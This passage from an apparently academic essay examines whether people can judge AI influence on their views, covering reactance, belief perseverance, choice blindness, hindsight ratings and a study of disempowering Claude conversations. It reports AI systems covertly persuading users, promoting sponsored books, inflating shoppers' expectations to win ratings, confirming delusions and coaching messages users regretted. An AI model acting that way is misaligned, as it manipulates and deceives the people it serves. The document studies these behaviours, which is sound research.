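People who discover that somebody tried to steer them often reject whatever they were steered toward. Psychologists call this reactance, and Salvi and colleagues use it to explain the fall in keep rates. Reactance makes a debriefing hard to interpret, because people may reject a choice they would have made anyway and been happy with.

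The results for the neutral chatbot suggest that at least some readers rejected a book nobody had steered them to. One book in five was sponsored, so readers who ignored sponsorship would have picked a sponsored title about 20% of the time. With the neutral chatbot, 26.8% did. If placing those titles first accounts for the difference, it steered about 7% of readers, which would be eight or nine of the 122 who kept their book before the debriefing. But 14 of the 122 gave theirs up afterwards. These numbers are small, and those 122 may not have been typical.

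The keep-or-dollar question may have encouraged this, because readers had to judge both the book and the chatbot with one answer. Asking Dana separately about the tax and the company should keep some of her anger out of her answer about the tax.

Participants may also try to give the answer they think the researchers want. Both debriefings made that answer fairly obvious. Smith and colleagues told people that the adviser had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and Salvi and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation. Praising the advice after hearing this would be a little embarrassing. The dollar offers some protection, since readers had to give up something real to make a point, whereas they could lower a rating from 5 to 4 without giving anything up.

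Readers who saw a warning and labels knew while shopping that the chatbot would promote some books, yet their keep rate fell by 5 points after the debriefing, just like the keep rates of readers who had no warning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels showed which books were sponsored without making readers see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion, so the debriefing would have told them something new. But the tone of the debriefing could also have changed their minds. Researchers could test this by describing the same facts to one group as manipulation and to another as advertising.

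### Loyalty and beliefs that outlive their evidence

Other biases make people more likely to stand by a change. People tend to defend choices they have already made, and a reader who turned down a dollar a few minutes ago may not want to seem inconsistent. Dana may also stay at 70 because she has just given the researchers that number.

Researchers can keep people from defending an earlier answer by asking each person only once. They would debrief one randomly chosen group before asking anything, ask another group without debriefing them, and compare the averages. Readers might still feel attached to the book they had picked. This design also shows only the net difference between groups, so it hides the individual reversals that matter in the book experiment. To see those as well, researchers would also need to run the design that asks each person before and after the debriefing.

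More troublingly, people may believe a debriefing and still be swayed by the original influence. In a 1975 study, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them false scores suggesting they were either very good or very bad at it. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, regardless of the students' answers. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than those who had received low ones. Observers who watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, also rated the high-scoring students as more able.

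People can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake, which psychologists call belief perseverance. A likely reason is that people start to explain a result as soon as they hear it. A student who is told she scored high on a task may remember that she has always been good at reading people. When she learns that the score was fake, she discards it but keeps the memory, which still seems to show that she is good at the task.

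The readers in the book experiment could have done something similar. The persuasive chatbot praised sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language, and told people how well those books suited their tastes. A reader who learns that the recommendation was an advertisement may trust the chatbot less but still expect the novel to be gripping. If the reader then keeps the book, that would look like endorsement, even though the choice still depended on the sales pitch.

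The results of Smith and colleagues fit this explanation too. By the end, everyone knew that the adviser had been manipulative and what its goal was. But people who learned this only from the debriefing still rated the advice as more accurate (3.93 versus 3.15) and were more willing to act on it (3.63 versus 2.81) than people who had seen the tactics flagged during the conversation. Early impressions may have lasted, but the two groups also had somewhat different conversations. People who saw the flags could challenge the adviser as they went along, so the advice itself may have differed.

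People can reasonably keep a belief after losing the evidence that prompted it. Suppose Dana learns that the nurse does not exist. The story had reminded her of two neighbors who cannot drive, and she stays at 70 because of them. The neighbors are real and are a good reason to support the buses, but she may not have looked equally hard for reasons to oppose the tax. A third rating of 70 doesn't show whether she has found better reasons or just has a one-sided selection of them. Asking her to explain herself may not help, because people sometimes give sincere reasons for choices they never made.

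Ross and colleagues found that most of the mistaken self-assessments disappeared when they also explained perseverance and how it could affect the students. Researchers who study AI persuasion could similarly tell Dana that the nurse was invented, that people often keep the impressions such a story leaves behind, and that she should consider what she would think if she had never heard it. This would be a fairer test than telling her only the bare facts. But it would also influence her more, and a forceful version could talk her out of a view that she has good reasons to hold.

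### Not knowing whether one was moved

So far, Dana's researchers have assumed that the assistant moved her from 50 to 70. When they debrief her, they can tell her that it tried to change her mind, but usually not how much it changed her mind. This is hardest to determine when the average effect is small.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used as an everyday assistant. After a four-week trial period, the researchers secretly changed its instructions for 1,422 of them. The new instructions told it to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, these users' opinions were 0.034 standard deviations (about 0.05 points on a five-point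 scale) further in the direction of the chatbot's arguments than those of people who used the unmodified version. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about half a point, ten times as much.

Imagine telling one of these users about the instruction. They would naturally ask whether it had worked on them, and the researchers could not say. An average of 0.05 points could mean that:

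- everyone moved by 0.05 points;
- one user in twenty moved by a full point and nobody else moved at all;
- one in ten moved a full point toward the chatbot's side, while one in twenty moved a full point away from it.

The experiment compares the averages of randomly assigned groups, and those averages would be the same in all of these cases. It also can't show which users changed.

Comparing a user's answers from before and after can't reliably show whether the AI changed that user's mind. Over eight weeks, people may change their minds about basic income because they lost a job or read an article, or they may tick a different box without having changed their minds. The scale is also too coarse. The final survey averaged three five-point questions, so the smallest possible change in one person's average is a third of a point, more than six times the average effect.

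In 40% of cases the subject never came up, so researchers could use the chat records to assure those users that the chatbot had never argued with them about it. For the rest, the records show what the chatbot wrote but not what difference it made, and the users probably don't know either. They had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in only two or three of them on average. Their ratings of how much they felt the chatbot was trying to persuade them were only 0.13 points higher than other users' on a five-point scale.

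Even when an influence has a large average effect, individuals can't tell whether it changed their own choice. Judging by how often readers chose sponsored books from the search page, more than a third of those who picked one with the persuasive chatbot would have done so anyway, assuming the chatbot put nobody off sponsored titles. A reader who learns that her book was sponsored can't tell whether she is one of them.

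Dana's own 20-point rise is not conclusive either, because some of it may have nothing to do with the assistant. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, individual changes among people who used the ordinary chat averaged 15.3 points, with a standard deviation of 25. In the DISARM group, the average was only 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was still 22.6. Individual ratings evidently shift a good deal even when persuasion has little overall effect.

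This limits what people can endorse. Dana can still judge her present view and the hidden instruction, but she can't sensibly approve or disapprove of the assistant's effect on her opinion if nobody knows what it was. Researchers could instead ask her a conditional question, such as whether she would object if the assistant had caused half of her change. For users of the basic-income chatbot, the only realistic question may be whether they object to the attempt. Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, so objections to the attempt could be important even if no voter can tell whether it worked on them.

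## Can people tell which views and reasons are their own?

Asking Dana whether she endorses her move from 50 to 70 assumes that she can recognize both views as hers, and asking her why she moved assumes that she knows the cause. Psychologists have tested both assumptions and found that people are often wrong about which views are theirs and what changed them, without realizing it.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a mock consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look along the whole row before choosing. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, and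 many seemed to find the question bizarre.

The shoppers were confabulating, which means they sincerely gave reasons that had not caused their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, without observing what did. Their explanations are right when the real cause is obvious, but this method also leads them to name causes that had no effect. More than half of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered their ratings, but they rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise. Dana may likewise credit the nurse's story because it is the sort of thing that moves people, even if the cost figure had more influence.

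These results don't show that people are always wrong about what influences them. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations that would produce mistakes, and they accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics have misread the stockings study because they are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper can know which pair she prefers without knowing why. Similarly, Dana could be right that she now supports the tax even if she is wrong about what changed her mind. Her approval of the process is less reliable, because the process she approves of may not be the one that changed her mind.

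### Choosing one face and defending another

The stockings study shows a pattern across a group, but it can't show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Strandberg (2020) explains in *The malleability of political attitudes* that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues wanted a test that worked on individuals, and found one in card magic.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had 120 people choose the more attractive of two women's faces, 15 times over. Three of the 15 rounds went like this:

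1. The experimenter held up two photographs, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind the cards.
2. The participant pointed to the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen one with a sleeve.
4. The participant picked up the face they had just rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they claimed in a later interview to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Even people who had unlimited time and saw two quite different faces noticed no more than 27% at the time. The researchers named this failure choice blindness. According to Strandberg, almost everyone said they would notice such a swap when asked before learning of the trick.

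The explanations for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces people had chosen. Some must have been confabulated, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman was holding a photograph of a dark-haired one and said that they liked her dark hair. But a few people evidently remembered something of their real reason, because they described their original choice, for instance by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

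### Opinions on the opposite side

People may not care much about the faces of strangers, but Hall and colleagues tried a similar trick with moral opinions in a 2012 experiment, shortly before a Swedish general election (discussed in Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019, *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*). Participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 9. The experimenters then secretly reversed two of the statements and left the ratings unchanged, so a person who had agreed that welfare matters more than personal integrity now appeared to have agreed with the opposite. An experimenter asked participants to explain their answers.

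Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversals of general moral principles and nearly half of the reversals on current issues. In all, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion. They were somewhat better at noticing reversals of strong opinions, but still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Participants who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

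The researchers in that experiment revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether the reversed opinions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. In their first experiment, 140 people on a university campus used a line from 0 to 100 to mark how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, including one about moving control of schools from local to national government. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person on a tablet, which had moved two of the marks across the midpoint. Someone who had marked 80 might see a mark at 25.

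Half the participants only read out each statement and said where their mark was. The other half also explained aloud why they held that view. Everyone could press a button to change a mark that looked wrong. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people. The researchers also timed the explanations, tested participants' analytical thinking and asked about their political involvement.

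In both experiments, people corrected about half of the altered answers, and their opinions on those questions barely moved afterwards. When they accepted an altered answer, their later ratings moved substantially toward it. The table shows the average movement across both experiments, in points out of 100.

| What participants did with an altered answer they accepted | Shift a few minutes later | Shift a week later |
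|---|---|---|
| Said where the mark was | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Also explained the view aloud | About 30 points | About 20 points |

After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from where they started. For answers the tablet had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%. These people had come up with their own arguments for their new position, and nobody had given them any others.

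The extra effect of explaining is less certain than the table suggests. It appears only among accepted answers, and people who had to explain themselves accepted somewhat fewer of the altered answers (about 45%, compared with 55%). Those they did accept may have been ones they cared less about. Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining added only about 3 points to the first shift in each experiment, which could be due to chance. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer didn't shift further either. Explaining may help some people catch the error but entrench it in others.

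Strong attitudes again gave partial protection. In the second experiment, people had rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average for the answers they later corrected, and at 58 for those they accepted. People who scored well on the analytical test also tended to correct more answers, but those who were more politically involved did not. Once people had accepted an altered answer, confidence in the original didn't make the shift any smaller.

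### Swapped AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on the kind of judgment that developers use to train AI models. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. Four times, Wu showed each annotator the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked for a written justification. The annotators missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

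One annotator picked a response explaining that people came to associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The annotator praised this response as specific and accurate.

Wu sorted all 200 justifications by which response they seemed to describe.

| Type of justification | What the annotator wrote | Number | Share |
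|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | That this was not the response they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Accepted | Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Recalled | Reasons that fit the response they had really selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Generic | Vague praise that could fit either response | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% is a poor guide to how many people adopted the swapped choice, because more than a third of the justifications described the annotator's real choice, as if the annotator had written from memory and barely looked at the page. Only about a fifth clearly drew on the swapped response. The generic ones could belong to either group. AI models did most of the sorting of justifications, and Wu suggests that people should check a sample.

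Many of the annotators may also have had no firm preference to begin with. They agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Dana probably holds her opinion about a tax she will have to pay more firmly than an annotator holds a preference between two answers to a question about Lucifer.

### How asking "why?" can change the answer

Suppose the researchers ask Dana, "Do you endorse this change, and why?" To explain why, she has to make a case for the buses, and she may believe it more strongly once she has made it. The interview would then be partly responsible for her endorsement.

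This could happen even if nobody deceives her about her earlier view. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues asked 145 students how much they avoided unpleasant experiences that might be useful. One group explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and 80% missed the change. Another group explained answers altered in the same way, but knew they were hypothetical. A week later, both groups gave less avoidant answers to those questions, with no large difference between them. The effect did not spread to related beliefs, but people can apparently talk themselves toward a view they know isn't theirs.

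Giving reasons can also lead people away from what they think. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe studies in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to list reasons why their romantic relationship was going well or badly, and those people then rated the relationship differently than before. In a related study, people who gave no reasons more accurately predicted how their relationship would turn out. People may mention whatever is easy to put into words and then adjust their attitude to match. If Dana mainly likes the buses because the city feels fairer with them, she might cite the ridership forecast instead, and then wonder whether it is good enough to justify the tax.

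Researchers can reduce this problem by taking Dana's rating before they ask for her reasons. They can also measure how asking for reasons affects later ratings by asking only a random half of the participants for reasons, then asking everyone for another rating a week later.

### A wrong report or a new preference?

A person who defends a swapped choice may not be mistaken about their own mind. Hall and colleagues had shoppers taste two jams and pick a favorite, then asked them to taste it again but secretly gave them the other jam. A shopper who picked grapefruit might then praise cinnamon-apple. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett distinguish two interpretations. On the choice-error interpretation, she still prefers grapefruit and is wrong about what she chose. On the choice-change interpretation, she now prefers cinnamon-apple and says so correctly, but hasn't noticed that her preference changed.

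When people don't notice that the option they chose has been swapped for the one they rejected, their preference seems to change in at least some cases. We normally believe people who sincerely report a preference and can defend it, and their later behavior often fits the new preference. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people the same pairs of faces twice. People picked the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 44% of the time when they had missed one. In more than half of the missed-swap cases, then, they picked the face they had originally rejected.

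The political results suggest something in between, since the shifts were large but shrank by a third to a half within a week, as if the old opinion still had some influence. Strandberg and colleagues think people judge their own opinion by combining their memory of the first answer with the record in front of them. That is fairly sensible, because records of our own answers are usually right.

If choice change is the better interpretation, Dana's report that she supports the tax can be true even though an outside influence produced her support. That might satisfy Frankfurt, but a historical theorist would learn very little from her report about how she came to hold the view. If choice error is the better interpretation, even her report of her present view is open to doubt.

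People may also notice the swap and not mention it. Nine of Wu's annotators flagged none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, and Wu cites a 2025 experiment by Grassi and colleagues in which changes in people's pupils suggested that some had noticed without reporting it. In the moral survey, some participants sensed something was off but assumed they had misread the statement. However, Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original face experiment confirmed that the effect was real and that people had not simply been afraid to speak up. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, adds that many people miss swaps even when researchers take attention, engagement and social effects into account. Politeness also can't easily explain why people repeated part of a false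 answer on paper a week later.

Silence is still a problem for anyone who measures endorsement. If Dana feels uneasy about her recorded answer but doesn't object, the researchers will count her as endorsing it.

### A swapped record and a changed mind

An assistant that argues with Dana gives her reasons, some of which may be good, whereas a person who adopts an answer that an experimenter swapped has learned nothing new about the issue. The rates of choice blindness therefore don't show how often people misjudge views they reached through argument.

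But argument can also make people forget what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high school students about busing, which meant taking children to schools outside their neighborhood to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed with one another into groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against them. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it.

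The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answer and warned that they would check it. Students who had not been in such a discussion remembered accurately. The former supporters remembered, on average, having been opponents all along. None of the students who had been in a discussion said it had changed their position.

Dana could tell the researchers just as sincerely that she has always been at about 70. If they asked whether she endorses the change, she would say there wasn't one. An assistant that remembers past conversations could make this worse by wrongly telling her that she had already said she favored the tax, which would closely resemble a real choice-blindness experiment.

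### Checking the answer against a record

Researchers can guard against such mistakes by keeping a baseline record that neither Dana nor the assistant can alter. Before the conversation, they would save her rating of 50 and a sentence or two in her own words about why she chose it. Afterwards, they would ask her to recall the rating before showing her the record. If she remembers 70, they will know that she did not notice the change, and once she has seen the record she can start to judge it.

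Researchers should point out the difference between the two ratings, because people may overlook it. In the 2013 face experiment, participants noticed 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% when the experimenter handed them the photograph they had originally chosen. They missed most of the rest even after holding both pictures.

A true record can also influence Dana. People moved toward a false record in the political experiments, so a correct one might move her back toward 50 just because it looks official. The researchers could measure this effect by showing the record to a random half of the participants. They could also test how well Dana recognizes her own answers by altering one on a minor subject, such as library opening hours. If she accepts the false answer and defends it, they should give less weight to her claim that 70 is what she really thinks. They would have to correct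 the false answer afterwards, because it might otherwise have a lasting effect on her view.

A choice that costs Dana money gives her a reason to consult her own wishes instead of agreeing politely, as the choice between a book and a dollar did. For example, researchers could give her ten dollars and let her keep it or donate any part of it to the campaign for or against the tax. This would test how much she cares better than another rating would, but it wouldn't show where her preference came from. The swapped faces changed people's later choices as well as their ratings, although those choices cost them nothing. If Dana gives five dollars to the campaign for the tax, she presumably wants it to pass, but she may want that only because of the assistant.

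## Does a later judgment reveal more than an immediate one?

Dana might regret her five-dollar donation by the weekend, so researchers could also ask her again later, a method called delayed re-evaluation. People do the same when they sleep on a decision. Whether the later answer is better depends on what happened in between.

### What a delay changes

In the months after Dana's conversation, her feelings about the nurse may cool. She may learn something new, for instance that the assistant was instructed to argue for the tax. If the tax passes, she will start paying it and may ride the buses. She will also forget much of what the assistant told her.

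Letting Dana's emotions cool helps if a passing emotion was distorting her judgment, as Watson thought desires can. But emotions can also make people notice things. If the story showed Dana for the first time how a missing bus line affects someone who works night shifts, her concern was reasonable, and her judgment gets worse as that concern fades.

New information improves her judgment if it is accurate and reasonably balanced. But researchers could have given her the same information on the first day. Waiting also exposes her to campaign advertising, another influence she may or may not endorse.

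Experience is harder to replace. Dana can read a ridership forecast in a minute, but she may not know how much she minds the tax until she pays it. This matters most for preferences, because she can't learn from a budget document what she will enjoy or resent.

Forgetting mostly makes a later judgment worse. Dana may remember the forecast but forget that the assistant supplied it, and she can't assess a process she no longer remembers. Forgetting also helps a little, because she is less likely to defend her first rating if she has forgotten it.

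| What the delay brings | When it improves the judgment | Can researchers provide it without waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler emotion | The emotion was distorting the judgment | Only partly, for instance with a short break |
| New information | The information is accurate and balanced | Yes, with a briefing |
| Experienced consequences | The consequences are typical of the advice | Only by simulating them |
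| Forgetting | The person was defending an earlier answer | No, but a transcript can undo some of it |

A belief can last without the person endorsing it. In the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, the false answers that people accepted still affected their opinions a week later. Persistence doesn't show that people endorse beneficial changes either, such as the effect of a chatbot's debunking of conspiracy theories, which still held after two months. Dana may still be at 70 because she has thought it over and agrees, because she hasn't thought about it since, or because nobody has told her about the instruction. If she returns to 50, that doesn't show that she rejects the influence, since she may just have forgotten the arguments. Researchers therefore have to ask what she thinks of the influence as well as repeat the question about the tax.

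### Rating a conversation again two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE to collect immediate and later ratings of AI responses during everyday use. Eight people used it for two weeks. When someone talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, BITE asked them to rate the response on several five-point scales. When they later opened an email in Gmail that was on the same topic and shared enough words with the conversation, BITE showed them the original exchange again and asked for a new rating. The researchers treated the email as a rough sign that the person might have acted on the advice.

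The extension recorded 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

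Every average moved in the unfavorable direction, but only the change in trust was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05), meaning that a result at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real change.

This is weak evidence. The sample is so small that the drop in clarity ratings wasn't significant even though all 29 changes were downward. A test that treated the 71 pairs as independent would have given a tiny p-value, so the researchers presumably used something closer to one average per participant. That is sensible, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it leaves at most eight data points. They also ran five tests. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. A standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01,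 and the result for trust doesn't meet that threshold.

The study also had no comparison group, so the ratings may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the advice. People who start with a high rating have more room to go down than up. Asking for a second rating may suggest that the first needs correcting, and one participant said the repeated surveys had made them more wary of the AI's flattery. Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded conversations, so the results are hard to generalize to political opinions or personal decisions.

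The interviews are more useful because participants explained why they had changed their minds. One had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another raised their ratings of a response about a school project after reading several papers. Participants mostly attributed their changes of mind to checking the advice or seeing how it turned out, rather than to the passage of time alone. The researchers acknowledge that hindsight bias may also have contributed.

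### Showing people the outcome straight away

If later judgments differ mainly because people know more, researchers should be able to get similar judgments without waiting. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people shop in a simulated store. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask a chatbot which products met it. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings, which an evaluator gives after seeing how a purchase turned out.

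Participants decided whether to buy a product and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot a second time, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
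| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they saw the outcomes. The first chatbot's rating then fell by more than a point. This happened within a single session, which left people little time to calm down or forget, so new information must explain most of the drop.

Immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight were correlated with how good the purchase was, but ratings of the other chatbot showed no significant correlation. An immediate judgment is therefore more informative if the adviser was honest. Dana's researchers can't assume that her assistant was honest, because that is part of what they want to find out.

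The explanation in *RLHS* is that an immediate rating depends on what the person expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic. A hindsight rating depends on what happened, which the chatbot can't change by describing a product more favorably.

Waiting for real outcomes would make training slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A large language model played the shopper, predicted the outcome of each purchase and judged the chatbot. For evaluation, they used a separate score they call true utility. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing, −1 if the product fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for one chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

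| Feedback used in training | Simulated satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes from a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes from the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Even the weaker simulator was much better than none, but it only had to predict whether a product met a stated requirement. To simulate hindsight for Dana, a model would have to predict ridership, her tax bill and how she would feel about both. It might avoid the assistant's exaggerations and still be wrong. The researchers also gave the shoppers in the human study their requirements, so the study didn't involve the shoppers' own preferences.

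Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as the evaluator sees more of the consequences. They add up the rewards a person receives in each later period and give distant periods less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each period that passes. If the evaluator sees N periods, the estimated difference between two assistants can be wrong by at most

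γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ).

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, so the largest possible total is 10. The error can be as large as 9 when N is 0, but it is at most about 1.1 after 20 periods and about 0.05 after 50.

The case for a long delay rests on a proof that assumes the person's preferences stay the same throughout. That is reasonable for someone who needs an 8K television, but much less so for Dana, since the researchers are asking about her because her preferences may have changed.

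Some researchers ask people to imagine the delay. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters compared answers to people seeking advice online and were told to imagine the person following the advice for the next few months. This may encourage raters to think ahead, but it gives them no new evidence about what would happen. Real follow-ups are uncommon. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, leaves the consequences of following that advice to future research.

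### Approval and regret in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of later regret in real conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations, so that nobody had to read them:

1. A small model screened 1,499,397 conversations and removed those with little relevance, such as routine coding. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model rated each remaining conversation for three kinds of disempowerment potential, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe.
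3. If any rating was moderate or severe, the model looked for evidence that the user really had adopted a false belief, made a value judgment that wasn't their own or taken an action that didn't reflect their values.

The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
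| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically relies on the AI for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands many decisions and actions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate for any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software. These rates are approximate. In a check on 50 conversations, the larger model's rating matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The screening step also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

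The researchers applied the same classification to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't show that people liked the risky parts, since nobody rated a safer version of the same conversation. Anthropic also warns that people who leave feedback may not be typical users. But if these users had clearly seen the risk and disliked it, we would expect lower ratings.

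Training on preferences doesn't necessarily reproduce this pattern exactly. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The responses it picked were about as disempowering as the responses overall.

Where the researchers found evidence of actual harm, approval varied with the kind of harm. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of the original conversations (roughly 720) and taken actions they regretted in 0.018% (roughly 270). Many of the regretted actions involved sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached users to write. Users later said things like "it wasn't me". In the rated sample, conversations with regretted actions had fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs had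 more than average. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the user took it because of the AI and later expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that it didn't reflect their own judgment. This excluded anyone who sent a message and was pleased with it. A false belief could count without any regret. The study therefore can't show that people regret actions more often than beliefs, and it isn't surprising that users who regretted an action gave fewer thumbs-up. The lack of regret among people with false beliefs is more informative, because the definition of a false belief didn't depend on whether they expressed regret.

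### Why regret misses false beliefs

A person who wants to reconcile with a former partner may send a bad message and soon find that the partner has blocked them. They can regret the message without changing their values or worldview.

People can't regret a false belief until they realize it is false, and the belief itself may stop them from realizing it. Suppose an assistant convinces someone that his colleagues are conspiring against him. He accuses them, and they start avoiding him. Anyone else would see that his mistake caused this, but he takes it as further proof of the conspiracy. A change in values can also keep a person from recognizing it as a mistake, as Beth's did. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in the week's conversations, but to confirm such a case, they also required the user to disown the adopted value.

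Regret is therefore useful evidence that someone doesn't endorse a change, but its absence is weak evidence that they do. If Dana votes yes because she believes an inflated ridership forecast, she won't regret her vote until the buses run half empty or someone shows her the city's own figures.

The study also undercounts regret because the researchers examined each conversation separately. They counted a user's regret only if the user acted on the advice and then returned to the same conversation to tell Claude. Someone who regrets a breakup message three weeks later may tell a friend, start a new conversation or stop using Claude. The researchers therefore treat their figures as a probable lower bound.

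However, expressed regret isn't always a considered judgment. Some users said immediately that they regretted a message, presumably while still upset about the reply. If the other person had answered warmly, those users might have thanked Claude for the same message.

### Luck, adaptation and missing answers

The warm reply is an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by how good it was given what people knew at the time. If the assistant gave Dana an honest forecast with a fair account of the risks, but a recession then reduced bus ridership, she may decide that it misled her. A dishonest forecast could also come true by chance, and she might then approve of a process that deserved no credit. In Liang and colleagues' store, outcomes were good evidence because a chatbot's false claims could lead directly to a bad purchase. Outcomes are weaker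 evidence for a tax vote because many other things affect what happens afterward.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Dana may feel she always knew that the ridership forecast was too high, and blame the assistant for a mistake that careful experts also made. Researchers can reduce this bias by recording her expectations before she votes and asking about the quality of the advice separately from the result.

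People also adapt to what has happened to them. After paying the tax for three years, Dana may change what she values, like Elster's fox, because it is uncomfortable to think she wasted the money. Someone who learns to enjoy the bus has discovered something real, but her approval could sound exactly the same as Dana's. Treating the later Dana as the authority means accepting her values however she came to hold them, and some formal models do this by letting the final self judge everything that came before.

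Missing answers can also bias the result. People who resent an assistant may uninstall it and ignore the follow-up survey, while contented users may not bother to reply. If 100 people use the assistant and 45 of the 60 who answer a month later approve, researchers could report 75% approval, but the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on the other 40. In BITE, 111 of the 182 conversations never received a second rating, and the ones that did required a matching email.

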